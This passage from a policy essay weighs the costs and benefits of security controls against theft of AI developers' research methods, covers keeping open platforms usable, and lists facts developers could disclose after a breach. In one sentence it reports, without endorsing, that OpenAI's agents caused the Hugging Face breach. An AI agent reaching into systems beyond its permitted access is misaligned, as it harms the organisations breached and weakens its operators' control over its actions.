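2. The thief, or a buyer, can put those methods to use.
3. Security controls would prevent a useful share of thefts.
4. The lead they save is worth more than the research time they cost.

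Good evidence supports the first premise. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are a year ahead of a rival's needs about 35% as much computing for the same result (2^(−12/8) ≈ 0.35). A thief who gets all the developer's methods gains that advantage without doing the research.

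The second premise holds only for thieves with enough chips and data, such as large competitors or states. Methods also lose value as other researchers discover them independently, so a thief who needs a year to adapt stolen code may gain little.

The third premise is weaker for methods than for weights. Researchers can share some of the most valuable ideas in conversation or take them to a new job. In January 2026, a US jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI material on behalf of China, according to The Indian Express. Tighter GitHub permissions would not have kept him from documents he needed for his work. But they make it harder for a thief with one stolen token to take everything at once, including the many small details that people don't remember.

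A simple calculation shows when the fourth premise holds. Suppose a developer is *L* months ahead, a theft gives a rival a share *g* of that lead, and security controls lower the chance of such a theft by *d* a year. The controls then save an average of *L* × *g* × *d* months of lead each year. If they slow research by a fraction *s*, they cost 12*s* months. They pay off when

12*s* < *L* × *g* × *d*.

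| Lead | Share of the lead a theft gives away | Fall in the yearly chance of theft | Largest slowdown worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Half | 20 percentage points | 5% |
| 6 months | All | 20 percentage points | 10% |
| 6 months | Half | 5 percentage points | 1.25% |
| 2 months | Half | 20 percentage points | 1.7% |

These inputs are made up, and nobody appears to have published good measurements of any of them, but the table still shows why people disagree. Someone who expects controls to stop many thefts should accept a larger slowdown than someone who thinks the lead is short or that a determined state will get in anyway, who should accept only a small one. The experts RAND consulted disagreed in a similar way. They generally accepted both the need for strict security and its expense, but differed on whether the protection was worth it.

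The calculation also leaves out harm to everyone else. A company that loses its lead bears much of the loss itself, but if a stolen model helps somebody build a weapon, most of the harm falls on the public. Even companies that estimate their own losses correctly will therefore tend to choose less security than would be best for society, which is the strongest reason for legal duties.

Access tokens with narrow permissions, a delay before installing new packages, and separate repositories for the few most valuable methods are justified on almost any assumptions, because they slow research very little. ISL4 is much harder to justify for all of a company's research, though it might make sense for a small project that a hostile state would especially want to steal.

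### Keeping open platforms easy to use

Strict controls would do more harm on the public parts of GitHub and Hugging Face, where much of the value comes from ease of use. A student can download a model in the evening and publish an improvement the next day. AI developers also benefit from this openness, because their software relies on public packages that volunteers maintain. If every download required a company login and a hardware key, many students and volunteers would contribute less or go elsewhere.

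Openness also helps defenders. An outside researcher could analyse the malicious TanStack packages within about half an hour because anyone could download them. The Indian Express pointed out that AI developers want an open research culture because it attracts staff and can lead to breakthroughs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which methods developers should share, since wider access to some may benefit society.

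A platform can let anyone download public models freely while requiring a bound credential for a company's unreleased model. RAND excludes public models from its security levels because guarding one copy of a file is pointless when anyone may have it. Platforms should also include basic protections for private files, such as longer logs and download limits, in their cheaper plans. Otherwise, small developers will have to choose between paying for an enterprise plan and going without these protections.

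Public projects still need protection against tampering. Requiring a second authentication factor to publish a popular package inconveniences a few maintainers but protects millions of users, who can download it as before.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders usually learn about a theft only if the company announces it, the thieves advertise it or somebody leaks it. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details about its technology. Executives told staff and the board that April, but not the public or the police, according to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024). They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner information and did not seem to work for a foreign government. The public found out from a newspaper about 15 months later.

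SB 53 wouldn't have required a report of that theft either, because it involved no weights and no injury. Yet the stolen material included the kind of technical detail RAND now wants companies to protect.

In late October 2026, the security startup Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive model details. An Anthropic spokesperson said the data accessed included business contacts and basic account records. Both accounts can be true, because the spokesperson's list may not have been complete, but customers and regulators can't tell from them whether unpublished methods leaked.

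Similar care is needed when a company says it found no evidence of further access. The statement is strong evidence if the company has complete logs for the whole period, but very weak evidence if GitHub had already deleted its seven-day record of clones. Sharma, in *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*, advises companies that use an AI system not to rely solely on the supplier's statement, and to record what the incident meant for their own systems. He cautions that a supply-chain attack doesn't automatically count as a serious incident under the AI Act.

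The Hugging Face breach is unusually well documented because both the victim and OpenAI, whose agents caused it, published technical reports that readers could compare. When criminals steal code, any account besides the victim's normally comes from people trying to sell the code. OpenAI conceded in its report that some early signals could have led to a faster response, according to Axios.

Companies have good reason to keep some security details private. Anthropic removes parts of its security roadmap from the public version to avoid helping attackers, but gives the full text to all full-time employees, its board and the trust that helps oversee it. Its policy also provides for outside experts to review its risk reports. These experts could check controls that the public can't see, but only if they get access to the systems and logs as well as the company's description of them.

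After a theft, a developer could publish several facts without helping the next thief:

- when the thief first got access, when staff noticed and when the access ended;
- what kind of credential the thief used and how many repositories it opened;
- how many repositories the thief copied, and whether they held weights, training code or unpublished methods;
- which logs support these findings and what period they cover;
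- whether an outside investigator checked them.

CrowdSec published much of this after suffering a theft. An AI developer might reasonably withhold the names of its most secret projects, but it could still say how many of those projects the thief reached.
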